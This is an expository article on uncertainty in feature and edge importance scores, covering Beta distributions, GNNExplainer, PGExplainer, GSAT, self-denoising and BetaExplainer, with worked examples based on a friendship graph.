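# Importance as a distribution or a single score: uncertainty about which features and edges a model relies on

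## What a single importance score leaves out, and what a distribution can mean

Feature attribution is the branch of explainable AI that measures how much each part of an input contributed to a model's prediction. These parts, called features, might be the words of an email, the pixels of a photograph, or the income and debts of a loan applicant. An attribution method, or explainer, gives each feature a number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) counts dozens of such methods from the last decade.

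Each of these numbers is an importance score. In statistical terms it is a point estimate, a best guess with no indication of how accurate it is. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers and concluded that most widely used explainers give only a point estimate, which risks making users more confident than the method justifies. Other explainers return a probability, an interval or a whole distribution for each feature. Not all of these are error bars, and one of the most common adds no information to the score.

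### Scores, saliency maps and masks

An example similar to one in *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) is a model that uses people's friendships to predict which sport each person will take up. It predicts basketball for Mia, who has three friends, Ana, Ben and Carl. The model is a graph neural network, and its input is a set of nodes (people) and the edges between them (friendships). At each layer, it computes a message along every edge, pools the messages that arrive at each node, and uses the result to update its internal description of that node. Removing an edge stops its message from arriving, so we can ask how much the prediction depended on that edge.

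Suppose an explainer gives Ana's edge a score of 0.7, Ben's 0.6 and Carl's 0.1. If the input were an image instead of friendships, each pixel would get a score, and the scores laid over the picture would form a saliency map.

Many explainers find their scores using a mask, which multiplies the edges or features by values between 0 and 1 before the model runs. A value of 1 keeps an edge, 0 removes it, and anything between weakens it. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes soft masks, which allow any value in that range, from hard masks, which contain only zeros and ones. A threshold turns a soft mask into a hard one. At a threshold of 0.5, Mia's mask keeps Ana and Ben and drops Carl; at 0.65, it drops Ben too. Whether Ben belongs in the explanation therefore depends on a gap of 0.1 between two scores, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether that gap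 is real.

### Inclusion probabilities, distributions and repeated runs

Mask entries in graph explainers often have a probabilistic interpretation. Ana's 0.7 is then an inclusion probability rather than a dimmer setting. It is the chance that her edge is kept when the explainer draws a random hard mask. Ying and colleagues interpret their mask entries this way, as the expectation of whether an edge exists.

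If an edge survives with probability *p*, its survival is a coin flip with variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for Ana's edge and 0.24 for Ben's. This variance measures the spread of the coin flip, not uncertainty about *p*. Readers can calculate it from *p*, so printing it beside the score adds no information. An edge with *p* = 0.5 has the largest possible variance even if the explainer has determined *p* to three decimal places.

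A distribution over importance treats the importance value itself as unknown, and the explainer returns both a centre and a spread for it. The Beta distribution suits values between 0 and 1. Its parameters, *a* and *b*, give it mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and variance *ab*/[(*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)]. The ratio of the parameters sets the mean, and for a given ratio, a larger sum makes the distribution narrower. Beta(7,3) and Beta(70,30) both have mean 0.7, but their standard deviations are 0.138 and 0.046. The graph explainer BetaExplainer fits a Beta distribution to each edge.

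An inclusion probability can't show how well determined an edge's importance is. If we draw a probability from Beta(7,3) and then flip a coin that keeps the edge with that probability, the variance of the outcome is 0.21, of which 0.191 comes from the coin flip and 0.019 from the Beta. With Beta(70,30), the parts are 0.208 and 0.002, but the total is still 0.21. A method that records only how often an edge survives a random mask will therefore give the same result for a well-determined 0.7 and an uncertain one.

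A distribution also yields a credible interval, a range that contains the unknown value with a stated probability, given a Bayesian model and the data. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.93 for Beta(7,3) and from about 0.61 to 0.79 for Beta(70,30). BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of the explainer LIME, attaches such intervals to feature scores. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) displays credible intervals in a spam-detection example, where the colour of each word shows its score and the thickness of the word's border shows the width of a 90% credible interval.

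A cruder way to get an interval is to rerun the explainer and see how much its scores vary. LIME's scores can vary between runs because it samples randomly: it generates inputs near the one being explained, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as scores. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of six inputs and counted how often each feature made the top three. They had built the dataset so that three known features out of eight determined the label in each region. Different runs picked different features, and on several inputs LIME favoured the features that divide the data into regions over the three that mattered locally. When Zhang and colleagues shrank LIME's neighbourhood tenfold for one of these inputs, LIME picked the right features.

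A feature can appear in many runs even if the model doesn't rely on it. Repeated runs show how much the results vary, but they can't reveal an error that every run shares.

The bootstrap applies the same idea to data. It repeatedly samples the dataset with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. It then reruns the analysis on each sample and measures how much the result varies.

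### Does Ana really outrank Ben?

Reporting the spread separately from the mean helps when ranking edges. If the importance of Ana's edge follows a Beta(7,3) distribution and that of Ben's an independent Beta(6,4), the difference between them has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0191 + 0.0218 = 0.0409. The mean difference is therefore only about half its standard deviation of 0.202, and under a normal approximation the probability that Ana's edge is more important is 0.69. Multiplying all four parameters by ten leaves the means unchanged but raises that probability to about 0.93.

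| Ana's edge | Ben's edge | Means | Standard deviations | Probability that Ana's outranks Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(7,3) | Beta(6,4) | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.138 and 0.148 | 0.69 |
| Beta(70,30) | Beta(60,40) | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.046 and 0.049 | 0.93 |

A list of point scores would be the same for both rows, but the order is wrong about three times in ten in the top row and about once in fifteen in the bottom row.

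Independence is a strong assumption here. If Ana and Ben play on the same team, their edges may carry much the same information, so a mask that gives one a high weight can drop the other. Their importance values then move in opposite directions. With a correlation of −0.5 the 0.93 falls to 0.89, and with +0.5 it rises to 0.98. If an explainer reports a separate distribution for each edge but no correlations, the reader can't make this correction.

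Any error in the spread also affects the 0.93. If the fitting procedure narrows the distributions for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a penalty that favours clean-looking masks, the ranking probability rises even though we know no more about the ranking.

### Explainer, model and inputs

What a standard deviation of 0.14 means depends on what varied to produce it. Explainer uncertainty comes from the explanation method while the model stays fixed. Its sources are random sampling, random starting points, and too few queries to the model. LIME's changing top three is an example. If sampling is the cause, more queries will reduce the uncertainty.

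Model uncertainty arises because other models would fit the training data about as well but give different importances. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) isolated it by fine-tuning 200 copies of a language model for each text-classification task, varying only the random seed. They kept a subset whose accuracies did not differ significantly and explained texts that all the models classified the same way. Their explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, is deterministic, so any differences in scores came from the models. They measured agreement by correlating each model's scores with the average of the others'. The correlation was close to perfect when a particular first name marked each of the two classes. When one class had no marker word of its own, it fell to around 0.7 for that class, although the task was still learnable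 with perfect accuracy.

The third source, input-sampling uncertainty, applies when a score is an average over examples or prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) defines the importance of a connection inside a language model as its mean effect over a whole population of inputs, which researchers can only estimate from a finite sample. Uncertainty about this mean is easy to confuse with the spread of effects across prompts. If a connection's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, its average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.02. More prompts would reduce the standard error but not the standard deviation, which describes how the model's behaviour varies with the prompt.

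An interval for one of these sources of uncertainty doesn't measure the others, because it is computed by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed. The explainer of Loncour and colleagues is deterministic, so repeated runs on a single model would give an interval of width zero, even though a retrained model could give different scores. What a bootstrap interval measures depends on which data are redrawn. Redrawing the training data and retraining measures model uncertainty, while redrawing only the examples that go into the average measures input-sampling uncertainty.

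Uncertainty bands can be far too narrow when they leave out one source of uncertainty. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation of partial dependence, the average prediction as one feature varies, using data generated from a chosen formula so that the true curve was known. For a linear model of the correct form, 95% bands that allowed for model uncertainty alone contained the true value 34% of the time with 200 data points and 35% with 1,000. More data did not help because the uncertainty the bands counted and the uncertainty they ignored shrank together. Bands built from refitted models, which captured both, contained the true value 95% of the time.

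Molnar and colleagues also give a case where the ranking itself changes. They trained a random forest to predict heart disease from 918 patient records and measured permutation importance, the rise in prediction error after replacing a feature's values with random draws. The slope of a segment of the heart trace and the type of chest pain ranked highest both in a single forest and in an average over 15 refits. Among the other features, cholesterol and the resting heart trace ranked high in the single forest, while sex and a change in the heart trace under exercise ranked high in the average. Only the top two features had intervals that excluded zero, so a reader who saw the intervals would have put little weight on the rest of either list.

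Missing data adds uncertainty beyond these three sources. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) deleted up to 40% of the values in simulated datasets and filled the gaps before computing importance. Filling each gap once and treating the guess as real data made the confidence intervals too narrow. In most settings, only filling each gap several times and carrying the differences through to the final interval produced intervals that contained the true importance close to the stated 95% of the time.

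The uncertainty discussed so far is about an explanation. A separate line of research explains why a *prediction* is uncertain, and the two are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using uncertainty to explain a model's behaviour from assessing the uncertainty of explanations themselves. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller and Chiaburu, 2026) addresses the former, with "uncertainty attributions" that divide a prediction's uncertainty among the input features. If the model gives basketball only 55% for Mia, an uncertainty attribution might trace the low confidence to Carl, whose profile is blank. That result is again a set of point scores, with no indication of how reliable they are. The model could also be 99% sure of basketball while the split of credit between Ana and Ben remained very uncertain.

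### Coverage, and the true value it needs

Coverage measures how often, over many repetitions, intervals of a given kind contain the true value. Intervals labeled 95% are well calibrated if they contain it about 95% of the time. A credible interval is not guaranteed to have this coverage, because its 95% probability depends on the Bayesian model behind it, and a poor model can produce narrow intervals that miss the true value.

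Molnar and colleagues show that 95% intervals for permutation importance can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. They refitted linear models 15 times on subsamples of one dataset and built the intervals from the spread of the results. Coverage was between 21% and 25%. Refits that share data resemble each other too closely, so their spread understates the real uncertainty. A standard correction adds the ratio of test to training data to the variance formula, which for these subsamples makes the intervals about three times as wide. This raised coverage to between 59% and 72%. With fresh data for every refit, which real projects seldom have, coverage was 94% or 95%.

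In that experiment, the target for coverage was the average importance over all the models that the training procedure would produce, which Molnar and colleagues approximated with 10,000 separate runs. They also define a different quantity, the feature's importance in the process that generated the data, by applying the importance measure to the true function instead of the trained model. They point out that the true function is unknown in most applications. For a fixed model, a more modest target is the score that the explainer would reach with unlimited queries. Each of these is a legitimate target, but good coverage of one is no evidence about coverage of another.

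Even full knowledge of the model may not determine a feature's true importance. Suppose a model's output equals feature A, and feature B is an exact copy of A. Shapley values, a widely used measure of importance, average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, but the result depends on what "removing" a feature means. If it means swapping in values from unrelated examples, A gets all the credit and B gets none. If it means predicting the output from the features that remain, A and B split the credit equally, because either one is enough to predict the output. A tight interval around one half is therefore correct only under the second definition. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

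Researchers often get around this with a ground-truth explanation: they build a dataset in which known features or edges determine the label. This check is useful but loose. The trained model may predict the label correctly from other features or edges, and an accurate explanation of the model would then disagree with the ground truth. The ground truth also usually lists the edges that matter without saying how much each one matters. Such a list can show that Ana's edge should rank above Carl's, but it can't show whether an interval around 0.7 covers the true importance, because it gives no value for it.

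## Edge masks as inclusion probabilities: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT explain graph neural networks by giving each edge a number between 0 and 1. All three derive it as an inclusion probability, but a value of 0.7 means something different in each. They differ in whether they ever sample a random mask and in the value they give an edge that has no effect on the prediction.

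### GNNExplainer: from a random subgraph to a fixed mask

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, looks for a small part of the graph that is enough for the model to make its prediction. Let *Y* be the predicted label, with the probabilities that the model gives to each class, and let *S* be a subgraph, such as a subset of Mia's friendships. The method seeks the *S* with the highest mutual information with *Y*:

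MI(*Y*, *S*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*)

Here *H* is entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and largest when all classes are equally likely. The first term doesn't depend on *S*, because the model stays fixed. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the entropy of the prediction when the model's input is only *S*. A limit on the size of *S* stops the method from returning the whole graph.

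Mia has three edges, so only eight subgraphs are possible, but a graph with 100 edges has 2¹⁰⁰, too many to try. Ying and colleagues therefore treat the subgraph *S* as random and choose the probability distribution over subgraphs that minimises the average entropy, E[*H*(*Y* | *S*)].

A general distribution would need a probability for every subgraph. A mean-field assumption reduces this to one probability per edge by treating each edge as in or out independently of the others. A graph with 100 edges then needs only 100 numbers. If the edge probabilities for Ana, Ben and Carl are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, the chance of drawing Ana's and Ben's edges but not Carl's is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.38.

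Computing the average entropy would still take many runs of the model on different random graphs. Ying and colleagues instead run the model once on the average graph, in which each edge has a weight equal to its probability. They justify this with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to its value at the average. If the entropy is a convex function of the edge weights, the inequality makes the new objective a lower bound on the old one, not an upper bound as they state, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the average entropy is small. They acknowledge that the convexity assumption fails for neural networks. They support the method with experiments, in which minimising the new objective with some added penalties often led to good explanations.

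The rest is ordinary optimisation. Each edge gets an unrestricted number *m*, which the sigmoid function σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns into a weight between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the graph's edges by these weights, runs the model, and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent for 100 to 300 steps. In practice it minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the class being explained, because entropy alone would also be low for a subgraph that made the model sure of the wrong sport. Finally, the program removes edges whose weights fall below a threshold.

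The coin flips appear only in the derivation. The program always runs the model with Ana's message at 70% strength. It never draws a random graph, so it doesn't test how the model behaves when her edge is present 70% of the time and absent the rest.

The penalties also affect the mask values. One penalty grows with the total size of the mask, and another grows with the entropy of each value, which pushes the values towards 0 or 1. Entropy falls from 0.61 at a value of 0.7 to 0.06 at 0.99, so moving from 0.7 to 0.99 reduces the second penalty regardless of how the model uses the edge. A value near 1 therefore does not necessarily reflect strong evidence for the edge.

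### PGExplainer: drawing the mask

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keep the random graph but drop the Jensen step. Their method, PGExplainer, also assumes that edges are independent and gives each one a probability θ of being kept. It draws several random graphs, runs the model on each, and adjusts the probabilities so that the predictions match the prediction on the full graph.

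Gradient descent can't work directly with edges that are either in or out, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the drawn graph as it was. Luo and colleagues therefore draw weights from the binary concrete distribution, a smooth stand-in for a coin flip. The program draws *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the weight

*w* = σ((log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + ω)/τ), where ω = log(θ/(1 − θ)).

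The temperature τ controls how close each sampled weight is to 0 or 1. For θ = 0.7, ω is about 0.85. If the draw is *u* = 0.2, the weight is 0.37 at τ = 1 and 0.005 at τ = 0.1. If *u* = 0.5, the weight is 0.70 at τ = 1 and 0.9998 at τ = 0.1. The weight exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.7 at any temperature, so as τ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3.

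GNNExplainer fits a separate mask for each prediction, whereas PGExplainer trains one small neural network that computes ω for each edge from the model's internal representations of its two nodes. Once trained, this network can explain new graphs without further fitting, which made PGExplainer up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer in tests by Luo and colleagues.

The random draws make 0.7 a real inclusion probability, at least during training. It is still a point estimate, unlike the Beta distribution that *BetaExplainer* (2024) fits to each edge. PGExplainer also keeps GNNExplainer's penalties on size and entropy, which can push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 regardless of the evidence.

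### GSAT and its preset rate

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer explain an already trained model, whereas GSAT (graph stochastic attention) trains the explainer and the predictor together. In GSAT, which Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, a shared network assigns each edge a probability *p* of being kept. Each edge is then kept or dropped at random, independently of the others given the input graph, and the predictor receives only the edges that are kept.

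The purpose of the randomness is to restrict information. GSAT rewards a random subgraph for being informative about the label and charges for how much information it carries about the input graph. The charge is hard to compute, so Miao and colleagues replace it with an upper bound: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the learned coin flips and coin flips with a preset probability *r*. For each edge it equals

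*p* log(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

This penalty is zero when *p* = *r* and grows as *p* moves away in either direction. If an edge doesn't help the prediction, moving *p* away from *r* only adds to the loss, so *p* settles near *r*. Miao and colleagues started *r* at 0.9 and lowered it in steps during training, to 0.5 on two datasets and 0.7 on the others.

Ana therefore can't interpret her 0.7 without knowing *r*. If *r* = 0.7, we would expect this value for an edge that carries no useful information. If *r* = 0.5, the value incurs a penalty of 0.08, which suggests that the edge helps at least a little. The coin-flip variance is even more misleading here, because with *r* = 0.5 it is largest for the edges that don't matter.

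The figures in the paper don't show this baseline, because Miao and colleagues rescale the probabilities in each graph so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Edges with probabilities of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 would appear as 0, 0.5 and 1, and so would edges with 0.30, 0.65 and 1.00. Rescaling preserves the order of the edges, but we can no longer tell whether any edge's probability was far from *r*.

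The randomness seems to help GSAT find the right edges. Miao and colleagues tested it on artificial graphs in which a small pattern, or motif, determines the label, while the rest of the graph matches the label 70% of the time in the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ground-truth edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. Guessing gives 50%, and GSAT reached 74%. Its AUC fell to 66% without the KL penalty, and to 56% when the predictor treated the probabilities as fixed weights instead of using them to sample edges.

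Miao and colleagues also tested how much the older methods' explanations depend on the model being explained. Luo and colleagues had explained one selected model per dataset. Miao and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds and explained each. The table shows AUC in percent, with standard deviations over the ten runs. BA-2Motifs is an artificial dataset in which each graph contains either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle. Mutag is a dataset of molecules, and the task is to predict which ones cause mutations.

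| Method | BA-2Motifs, one selected model | BA-2Motifs, ten models | Mutag, one selected model | Mutag, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 74.2 | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 72.7 | 62.0 ± 5.5 |
| PGExplainer | 92.6 | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 87.3 | 60.9 ± 17.1 |
| GSAT | – | 98.7 ± 0.6 | – | 99.6 ± 0.5 |

PGExplainer's standard deviation of 17 points on Mutag combines model uncertainty with explainer uncertainty, since the seed changed for both. The edge probabilities from a single run would not show any of this variation. GSAT's better results show that its predictor and explainer together pick out the known motifs. Because GSAT trains its own predictor, these results don't establish how well it would explain an existing model that has to stay unchanged. GSAT can start from an existing model, but it then changes the model's weights.

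On Mutag, PGExplainer selected good explanations in the first five to ten epochs, while its loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but substantially reduced the AUC. Miao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and point out that users without ground-truth explanations have no clear way to decide when to stop training.

### Two edges, either of which suffices

All three methods assume that edges are independent, which can hide how redundant edges depend on each other. Suppose Ana and Ben both play basketball, and the model predicts basketball for Mia if it receives a message from either of them. Ana's edge alone and Ben's edge alone are then equally good small explanations. A fair summary would give each explanation a probability of one half, so each edge's marginal probability would be 0.5. A subgraph drawn from this distribution always contains exactly one of the two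 edges, so the model still predicts basketball.

Independent coin flips with the same inclusion probabilities instead keep both edges a quarter of the time, exactly one edge half of the time, and neither edge a quarter of the time. The prediction fails when neither edge is kept. We therefore can't tell the two distributions apart from their inclusion probabilities alone.

An explainer that assumes independence will also avoid the 0.5 and 0.5 solution. Say that losing both edges costs 1, losing one costs nothing, and the size penalty is 0.1 for each edge kept:

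| Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Expected cost of losing both | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The solutions with the lowest loss keep one edge with certainty and drop the other. Their losses are equal, so the starting values or training noise determine which one the explainer returns. The mask values are then 1 and 0, which have no coin-flip variance, even though the choice between the edges was arbitrary.

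GNNExplainer reaches the same result in a different way. Suppose the model adds up the messages it receives, so that two messages at half strength have the same effect as one at full strength, and the loss is 1 − (*a* + *b*) when the edge weights *a* and *b* sum to less than 1, and zero otherwise. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then preserve the prediction perfectly, although random graphs that include each edge with probability 0.5 would fail to preserve it a quarter of the time. This loss function is convex and shows the problem with the Jensen step, since the loss on the average graph is 0 while the average loss over random graphs is 0.25. The size penalty is the same for 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, because both pairs add up to 1, but the entropy penalty favours 1 and 0.

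PGExplainer uses a shared network to assign edge probabilities, so if the model's internal descriptions of Ana and Ben are identical, their edges must get the same probability. The best value in this example is 0.9 for each. If the two friends differed slightly, even in a way irrelevant to basketball, the network could give one of their edges a higher probability than the other.

Under GSAT's penalty, a redundant edge can look irrelevant. If we replace the size penalty with a KL penalty of weight 0.02 and set *r* to 0.5, the lowest-loss solution puts one edge at almost exactly 1 and leaves the other at 0.5, the same value an edge with no influence would get. Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a subgraph that determines the label is an optimal solution of GSAT's original objective, but they don't prove that it is the only one. If two edges always appear together and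 each determines the label, either edge alone is an optimal solution.

Running the explainer from several starting points can reveal such ties if we keep each run's whole mask. If half the runs return only Ana and half return only Ben, the masks together show that the edges are substitutes. Averaging the runs edge by edge gives 0.5 for each edge again, which no longer shows that they are substitutes.

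In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) ran GNNExplainer five times per graph and found that the rankings from these restarts were often only weakly correlated. In a separate pilot, they couldn't confirm that the rankings had converged even after 1,600 steps, many more than the 100 to 300 that Ying and colleagues used. Redundant edges could explain the weak correlations, but so could a difficult optimisation.

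### When a model explains its own explanation

GSAT is one of several self-interpretable graph networks, which first compute an edge mask and then predict from the masked graph. We can check such a model by feeding the masked graph back in and computing a second mask. If the first mask captures what the model relies on, the second should resemble it. The two often differ, a problem known as self-inconsistency, and Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the causes in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*.

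The difference comes from a change in the input to the scoring step. The model scores an edge from its internal descriptions of the two nodes, which it builds from messages along the surrounding edges. The first mask weakens some of those messages, which changes the descriptions and therefore the scores. Random sampling isn't the cause, because these models normally use the probabilities as fixed weights once training is over. The model's parameters also stay the same.

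In four models on BA-2Motifs, Tai and colleagues found that the edges of the house or cycle kept nearly the same scores, while scores changed mainly for a subset of the other edges. They hypothesize that training gives some edges a stable positive signal and others a stable negative one, and leaves the rest with scores that depend on their surroundings.

To test this, they measured the correlation between how much an edge's score changed and how much the scores of neighbouring edges changed. Under a weak size penalty, this correlation was higher for unimportant edges than for important ones. As they strengthened the penalty, the scores of important edges also began to depend on their neighbours. At the strongest setting, the important edges could show the higher correlation, and the model's accuracy fell to 81%, from around 95–97% under weaker penalties. This fits the hypothesis, but Tai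 and colleagues note that they infer the three groups from behaviour and can't identify them in the model's parameters.

They use the instability to correct the scores, a method they call self-denoising. If an edge scores *m*₁ in the first pass and *m*₂ in the second, its new score is

max(0, (1 − η|*m*₁ − *m*₂|) × *m*₁),

where η sets the strength of the correction. Say Ana's edge falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in the second pass, while Ben's goes from 0.6 to 0.58. With η = 1, Ana's corrected score is 0.42 and Ben's is 0.59, so Ben now ranks first. The order reverses for any η above about 0.37.

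Tai and colleagues tested the correction on BA-2Motifs and three molecular datasets, with ten trained versions of each model. The table gives the average AUC in percent before and after the correction, for models built on GIN, a common type of graph network. GAT, CAL and SMGNN are other self-interpretable models.

| Model | BA-2Motifs | 3MR | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 99.3 → 99.5 | 97.3 → 98.7 | 83.5 → 87.4 | 91.7 → 93.1 |
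| CAL | 98.6 → 98.7 | 96.3 → 97.7 | 77.6 → 79.1 | 96.4 → 96.9 |
| SMGNN | 99.3 → 99.5 | 97.0 → 98.6 | 84.4 → 88.1 | 98.1 → 98.5 |
| GSAT | 99.3 → 99.4 | 98.4 → 99.2 | 90.7 → 92.2 | 99.0 → 99.1 |

AUC rose in all 16 cases, by at most 3.9 percentage points. The largest gains were on Benzene, where the original explanations had the most room for improvement. The correction requires only one more run of the model and added 4–6% to the computing time. With two other types of graph network, however, GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs fell by a few hundredths of a point.

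The effect on faithfulness was less consistent. Faithfulness is how closely the model's output on the explanation alone matches its output on the full input, and Tai and colleagues measured it by how often the predicted class changed. The rate fell from 2.1% to 1.1% for SMGNN on Benzene but rose from 0.4% to 1.2% for GAT on Mutagenicity. They argue that explanations that keep too much of the graph score too well on this measure. The GAT result supports this, since GAT's original mask averaged 0.89 and so left most of the graph in place. They also point out that the corrected masks differ from those used in training, which can change a prediction even if the mask has the right edges.

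Consistent explanations can still be poor. An earlier approach trains the model to produce the same mask again when given the masked graph. In Tai and colleagues' comparison, it often achieved a higher AUC than their correction. For GAT on Mutagenicity, however, it produced masks with an average value of 99.99% and an AUC of 82%, ten points below the original model. A mask that keeps every edge leaves the graph unchanged, so the second explanation is bound to match the first.

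Explanation ensembles, another earlier method, identify unreliable edges by comparing explanations from several copies of a model trained with different random seeds. Using five models, as Tai and colleagues did, increased computation by about 400%. In their main experiments, self-denoising each model before combining them worked better than the ensemble alone. This suggests that the two methods catch partly different errors, which is plausible because an ensemble captures model uncertainty, while self-denoising tests one fixed model under a changed input.

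Both methods return a single score per edge. The gap between two passes could be reported beside the score as a warning, but it isn't a standard error because it comes from one particular change to the graph. An edge with a stable score can still be unimportant.

### What removing an edge means

To interpret an inclusion probability, we need to know what happens when an edge is excluded. Di Mauro and colleagues show that exclusion can mean at least two things. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph, and the model recomputes everything that depends on the graph's shape, such as the number of neighbours. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

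Suppose the model averages the messages that reach Mia: 0.9 from Ana, 0.6 from Ben and 0 from Carl. The average is 0.5. If we suppress Carl's message, the average stays the same because his message was already 0. If we delete his edge, Mia has only two neighbours and the average rises to 0.75. Carl's edge therefore matters only under the definition that uses deletion.

The same choice arises with soft masks. Ying and colleagues' formula applies GNNExplainer's mask to the matrix that records the graph's edges. The version in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks, instead multiplies the messages by the mask after the model has computed its normalisation. This only partly suppresses an edge, so setting its mask value to 0 isn't equivalent to removing it from the graph.

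Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions give the same output if a model sums its messages and each message's weight doesn't depend on the other edges. GIN meets this condition, and in nine tests on GIN models the outputs matched to within rounding error. The outputs can differ in GCN, which scales messages by the number of neighbours, and in GATv2, which normalises attention weights across neighbours.

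They then measured how much the difference matters for 11 combinations of dataset and model type, each with 40 trained models. They built two rankings of the edges with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to an edge as its weight rises from 0 to 1. One ranking treated a falling weight as gradual deletion and the other as gradual suppression. They removed the top-ranked edges in steps, up to half of the graph, and measured how much the model's output changed. In nine of the 11 combinations, each ranking changed the output more under the kind of removal used to build it. A comparison of two explainers can therefore favour the one whose definition of removal matches the test.

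The results for GNNExplainer were less uniform. Di Mauro and colleagues tested the rankings from its PyTorch Geometric version under both suppression and deletion. The two tests gave clearly different scores in seven of the 11 combinations when scored by the model's raw output for the predicted class, and in nine when scored by that class's probability. Which test gave the higher score also varied, even for the same rankings. For GCN on BA-2Motifs, suppression scored higher by raw output and deletion scored higher by probability.

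The results also depended on whether the experiments removed links singly or in pairs. Graph networks usually represent a friendship between Ana and Mia as two directed links, one for messages in each direction. The main experiments ranked and removed these links separately, so a test could remove one and keep the other. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated each pair as a single edge in the integrated-gradients experiment, each ranking did better under its own kind of removal in all 11 combinations, up from nine.

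## Beta distributions over edges: BetaExplainer

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT all give each edge a single number. BetaExplainer fits a separate Beta distribution to every edge, so two edges can have the same centre and different spreads. Whitney Sloneker and colleagues introduced the method in *BetaExplainer* with genetics in mind. Biologists can train a graph neural network on a graph whose nodes are genes and whose edges are possible interactions between them. Confirming an interaction in the laboratory takes time and money, so they need a ranking to pick the most promising edges to test, and preferably some idea of how far to trust that ranking.

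Sloneker and colleagues found that existing explainers fell short on both counts. SubgraphX, which uses a tree search to find an influential subgraph, marks each edge as important or unimportant, so it can't rank them. GNNExplainer does rank edges, but it had performed poorly in an earlier benchmark on some kinds of graph, such as those whose edges mostly join nodes of different classes. Gene data seemed likely to be even harder, because single-cell measurements contain many zeros.

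### From a starting distribution to edge weights

BetaExplainer leaves the trained network unchanged. The user picks two positive numbers, α and β, and every edge starts with the distribution Beta(α, β). The program draws a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge, runs the network on the weighted graph, and compares the result with the original output on the full graph using the KL divergence, which GSAT also applies to its coin flips. It then adjusts each edge's α and β so that future draws reproduce the original output more closely, and repeats.

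The adjustment is a form of variational inference, which replaces a posterior distribution that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family. Here the family consists of independent Beta distributions, one per edge. Pyro, a software library for probabilistic models, does the fitting. In its standard form, variational inference maximises

E[log *P*(*y* | *M*)] − KL(*Q*(*M*) ‖ *P*(*M*)),

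where *M* is the set of edge weights, *y* the network's original output, *P*(*M*) the prior and *Q*(*M*) the fitted distributions. The first term rewards weights that reproduce the output. The second is a charge for moving away from the prior. The formula that Sloneker and colleagues print has no separate term for the prior, which makes it hard to tell how firmly the prior holds the fitted distributions in place.

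BetaExplainer justifies the Beta distribution on the grounds that updating a Beta prior with coin-flip outcomes gives another Beta distribution. If the prior is Beta(α, β) and an edge is important in *k* of *n* trials, the posterior is Beta(α + *k*, β + *n* − *k*). Starting from Beta(0.8, 0.6), seven successes in ten trials would give Beta(7.8, 3.6), with mean 0.68 and standard deviation 0.13. Each trial adds one to the sum of the parameters, so the distribution narrows as evidence accumulates.

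An explainer, though, has no such trials to count, only one graph, one network and one output. Sloneker and colleagues' likelihood takes one value if an edge's weight is at least 0.5 and another if it is below, so weights of 0.51 and 0.99 fit equally well. Combining a Beta prior with that likelihood doesn't produce a Beta posterior.

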